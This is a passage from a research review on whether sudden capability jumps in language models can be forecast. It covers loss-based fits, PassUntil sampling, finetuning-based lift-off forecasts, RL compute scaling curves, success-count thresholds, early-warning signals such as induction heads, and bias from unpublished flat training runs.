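The fit was close, with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) didn't require a lower loss. Choosing web text, code or other data made little difference. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve might mainly reflect a greater emphasis on code in recent training data.

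If this estimate holds more widely, any loss threshold for a skill will shift over time. A skill that once required a loss of 0.76 might appear at a higher loss a year later because better reinforcement learning or longer reasoning compensates. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to the leading closed models. The result also does not rule out sharp thresholds for individual skills. The formula is a straight line and the index averages many tests, so sudden changes could look smooth here for the same reason they do in average loss.

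The 2026 break gives another reason for caution. If ability followed loss closely, it should have accelerated at about the same time, but according to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in its own capability index. In a December 2026 research note, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Improving at this could raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

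overfeed.news lists a related point from Pachocki's post, that step-by-step reasoning doesn't reduce the perplexity a model achieves. A model that predicts the next token no better than its predecessor may therefore still solve a much harder problem by working through it.

Even a model with high loss can be capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite on text that includes one, but it could still be extremely capable. They raise the example because a company could game a limit based on loss. They expect that a trick this crude would be obvious, but subtler ones might not be. The example also means that a loss threshold for a skill can only be informative among models trained in broadly similar ways. Du and colleagues trained their models on the same body of text,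 so those models met this condition much better than OpenAI's 13 do.

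## Forecasting tests: can a jump be predicted while the curve is flat?

Forecasting a jump is a harder test of an explanation than fitting the explanation to a jump that has already happened, because the forecaster has to commit before anyone knows the result. Researchers can forecast whether a jump will come, when it will come, or how high performance will go, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others. For example, a researcher who tests a method only on tasks that larger models can already do may learn to forecast when a jump will come, but not whether one will come at all.

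### Small models as a guide to larger ones

The first methods use results from smaller models to forecast those of larger ones. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are right, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the second right answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2/40,000, or 0.005%. They assumed that the success rate of a model with N parameters follows exp(−cN^(−α)), fitted this curve to results from models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion.

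Their best forecast was 5.987% on a programming test, against a measured rate of 5.990%. The worst of their four question-by-question forecasts was 19% too high (0.31% instead of 0.26%). But the larger model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used for fitting, and took about 2.6 times as much computation to train. All four measured rates were also below 6%. The forecasts are therefore good evidence that growth during a plateau can be regular, but they don't show whether the jump that follows can be forecast.

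PassUntil also overestimates low success rates. Stopping at the second success gives an average estimate about twice the true rate, and stopping at the first turns a true rate of 0.1% into an average estimate of about 0.7%. Forecasts and measurements share this bias, so they can agree while both are too high.

On five of eight further tasks, success rose faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the sampling limit. Hu and colleagues fitted the accelerating curves afterwards but did not forecast them.

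Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when a jump would come. They trained weak models further on examples of a task, which made the jump appear at a higher pretraining loss, and more examples moved it further. They described performance as

A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score during the plateau, A is the slope after lift-off, and E is the loss at which lift-off occurs. They measured how E changed with the number of training examples, then extrapolated back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

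They forecast E to within 0.1 on four tests using only 3-billion-parameter models. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could forecast lift-off from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation, but on the other two tests they needed about half. An error of 0.1 can be substantial. In the same paper, a fall in loss of about 0.15 corresponds to enlarging LLaMA 2 from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. They forecast that lift-off on APPS, a difficult programming test, would come at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion with which to check this. They already knew that larger models succeeded on the four original tests, so those experiments tested forecasts of when a jump comes, but not of whether one comes.

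### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A model's probability for the right answer can grow steadily without a matching rise in accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a question with four options where the right one has a probability of 40%. The model answers correctly if the three wrong options have 20% each, but wrongly if one of them has all 60%.

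One study measured how closely scores on individual questions followed training computation in five model families. On the science test ARC Challenge, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when the score compared the right answer's probability with those of the wrong options, and it fell further when the score was accuracy. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option too. Averaging over questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them competes with the right answer.

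Grouping questions by difficulty can reveal changes that an average hides. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models. Among those below the jump, scores on easy questions rose and then fell as models grew, while scores on hard questions fell and then rose. These trends roughly cancelled, which kept the average flat. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, extended both, and averaged them. On MMLU, the combined curve predicted the rise, which a standard S-shaped fit missed.

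However, they identified the jump by eye on the full plot and used that point to decide which models to fit. So they mainly forecast how steeply performance rises after a known threshold. They also chose the flexibility of the two curves to suit the pattern they had already seen.

Later results have been less encouraging for simple forecasting formulas. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found a close linear relationship between pretraining loss and transformed task performance in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss predicts ability across model designs and sizes if the pretraining data stay fixed.

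### Forecasting how high reward training will go

For models trained by reward, the forecasts with the longest range concern the final level of performance. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the success rate R after computation C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/[1 + (C_mid/C)^B],

where R₀ is the starting rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the point at which half the gain has occurred, and B the steepness. They fitted the formula to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000.

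The fits usually excluded the first 1,500 hours because this made them more stable. In a run with a long plateau, a forecaster may have only those early hours. While C is far below C_mid, the forecaster can't tell from the data whether the curve has a high ceiling or an early midpoint. With R₀ = 0 and B = 2, a ceiling of 30% with a midpoint of 1,000 hours and a ceiling of 60% with a midpoint of 1,414 hours both give a success rate of about 0.30% after 100 hours. After 3,000 hours, the rates are 27% and 49%.

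*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this formula and a simpler logarithmic one. In mathematics, forecasts were reliable up to about twice the computation covered by the fitted data, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Both formulas fitted the early data with an average R² above 0.99, so a close fit didn't guarantee a good forecast. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also extrapolated late performance from copies of a model saved early in training. In its simplified poker example, performance already rose between those copies, so the test didn't involve a long plateau.

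*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many forecasting methods on 682 real training runs, showing each method the first 20% of a run. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 meant it was perfect. The best language model scored 0.70 on pretraining losses but 0.43 on reward training, where the best conventional curve fit in the main comparison scored 0.13. Language models could also use descriptions of the experiment, which helped with reward curves.

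### Counting successes before training starts

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) come closest to forecasting whether a reward-trained model will jump. Their small transformers played text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. After the key has failed twice, the best move is to try a hammer. The researchers made this switch rare in the pretraining data, then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only wins.

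Before reward training, the researchers calculated how many groups of attempts should contain at least one that switched to the hammer and won. Runs expected to have about 10 such groups had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch. The chance was even with 35 groups and nine in ten with 80. Counting successful attempts instead of groups worked less well, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the total number of attempts fixed, nine of ten runs learned the switch when the group size was 4 or 16, but only one of ten did when it was 256.

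No run had learned one especially rare switch within the original budget. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The researchers used all 400 runs, apparently including these 20, to fit the curve that converts counts into odds, so the match isn't a fully independent test. The threshold of 35 also depended on the training method, and a lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold.

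*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests a rougher predictor that doesn't need this calculation. It uses a model's pass@k before reward training to judge whether the training will help. This takes little compute, but for the rarest successes pass@k is zero at any practical k.

### Stop or continue after 100 steps without a success?

Suppose a run makes 768 attempts per step, as in DELTA, and none succeeds in the first 100 steps. By the rule of three, 76,800 failures imply a success rate below about 1 in 25,600 with 95% confidence, if attempts are independent and the rate is constant. The table shows what several constant rates would imply. Its last column uses the threshold of 35 successful groups from the key-and-hammer puzzles. It assumes groups of 16 attempts, which almost never contain more than one success at rates this low.

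| True success rate | Chance of the 100 empty steps | Chance of a success in the next 100 | Steps to expect 35 successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25,600 | 5% | 95% | 1,170 |
| 1 in 76,800 | 37% | 63% | 3,500 |
| 1 in 768,000 | 90% | 10% | 35,000 |
| 1 in 7.68 million | 99% | 1% | 350,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | Never |

Based on the failures alone, the chance of a success in the next 100 steps could be anywhere from zero to 95%. Choosing between the rows requires a prior belief about the task. If every success rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance would be about one half. That assumption favors a success, because it gives very little weight to tiny rates.

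It is easier to estimate how long waiting would take. At DELTA's speed, another 100 steps take about seven hours, 1,170 take three and a half days, and 35,000 take more than three months. Even at the upper limit, 500 more steps should produce only about 15 successful groups. If I could run only that many, I would change the reward or the problems instead of waiting. The threshold may well be different for another task, though, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that repeating the same problems helped more than their count predicted.

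The calculation also can't rule out a later jump. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it is reasonable to assume a constant success rate until the first success, because a group of failures gives the model nothing to reinforce. After that, the rate can grow. Suppose the success rate p starts at 1 in 100,000, which leaves a 46% chance of no success in the first 100 steps. If 1/p then falls by 22 per step, as in the earlier DELTA calculation, the rate reaches 1% after about 4,500 steps and 10% only four or five steps later. The rate can also fall, as it did when the switch to the hammer was too rare. Training cut the probability of switching by a quarter to a half because the models kept earning rewards with the key.

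One useful check is the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same score. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging it from the start, because a high share means the model has little to learn from, while varied scores around a high average suggest it has learned what it can. In the example the share is 100%, which confirms that the model gets no feedback but doesn't show how rare success is.

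Restarting a run probably wouldn't help. In the puzzle experiments, nine of ten runs learned the switch with an unbroken budget, but only three of ten did when the researchers split the same budget among eight fresh starts. A run with no successes has less progress to lose, but restarting doesn't improve its chance of getting one.

### Signs that came before a jump, and false alarms

A warning sign is useful only if it is usually absent when no jump is coming. Howe (2026) tested this with induction heads in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 small transformers with the same settings and different seeds, and raised an alarm when attention to the previous token passed a fixed level. The ability to copy repeated sequences appeared a median of 975 steps later. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the actual time in all 15 runs held out for testing, and in 19 of 20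 later runs with two new set-ups. A threshold on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' warning.

Howe then changed the artificial language so that knowing the previous token was useful even without copying. The alarm went off in all ten runs that could not develop the copying ability. Howe removed all ten false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in copying. Attention to the previous token can therefore be a good predictor of when the jump will happen without being enough to cause it, which agrees with the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues.

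The warning also came late, typically after about 84% of the wait for the jump across 80 runs. Forecasting the jump at 1.19 times the warning time worked better than adding a fixed 975 steps, because changing the learning rate or batch size could more than double the gap between the warning and the jump.

Other internal signs have had weaker tests:

- *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) fitted a formula for the formation of induction heads to five Pythia models, then predicted six others with a median error of 5%. Howe found that five Pythia model suites all acquired the ability after about the same number of tokens, so this family may be unusually easy to forecast.
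- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found a warning before the jump in 11 of 12 runs that grokked. Only one run failed to grok, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. For runs longer than about 39,000 steps, the fitted formula for the lead time would also place the warning before training began.
- *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* did compare runs that grokked with runs that hadn't within the training budget. Its internal measure separated them 100–200 epochs before the jump.

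Familiar external signs have also failed to predict jumps reliably. Partial credit rose before success on DELTA's HAS puzzles but did not lead to success on PREPEND. A rising probability for the right answer can be misleading too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options often rise together as models get larger, which can leave accuracy unchanged.

### The missing flat runs

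Researchers usually stop flat runs early and seldom publish them, which distorts the record in two ways. Suppose 100 runs are flat at step 400 and 10 of them would jump if continued. If researchers stop half of the runs at random, about 5 of the remaining 50 jump. If they publish every jump but only a tenth of the runs that stay flat, readers see about five jumps and four or five failures, so a flat run seems to have about a 50% chance of jumping instead of 10%. Early stopping also makes late jumps seem rarer than they are, because nobody observes a jump that would have come at step 5,000 if the run ended at step 400.

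Warning signs have the same problem. Researchers who look for a sign only in runs that jumped can measure how early it appears, but not how often it appears without a jump following. Howe's deliberately blocked runs help measure these false alarms, though artificial failures may differ from ordinary ones.

Public training logs aren't enough to estimate how often a plateau ends in a jump. Zhao and colleagues required complete curves for their main comparison and studied failed runs separately. No method reliably identified those failures in advance. Of the benchmark's 150 reward-training runs, they scored only the 133 whose curves changed after the first 20%. Their score divides a forecast's error by the error of repeating the last value, which is zero for a perfectly flat curve. For that estimate, researchers would need a record of every run they started, including when and why they stopped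 it.
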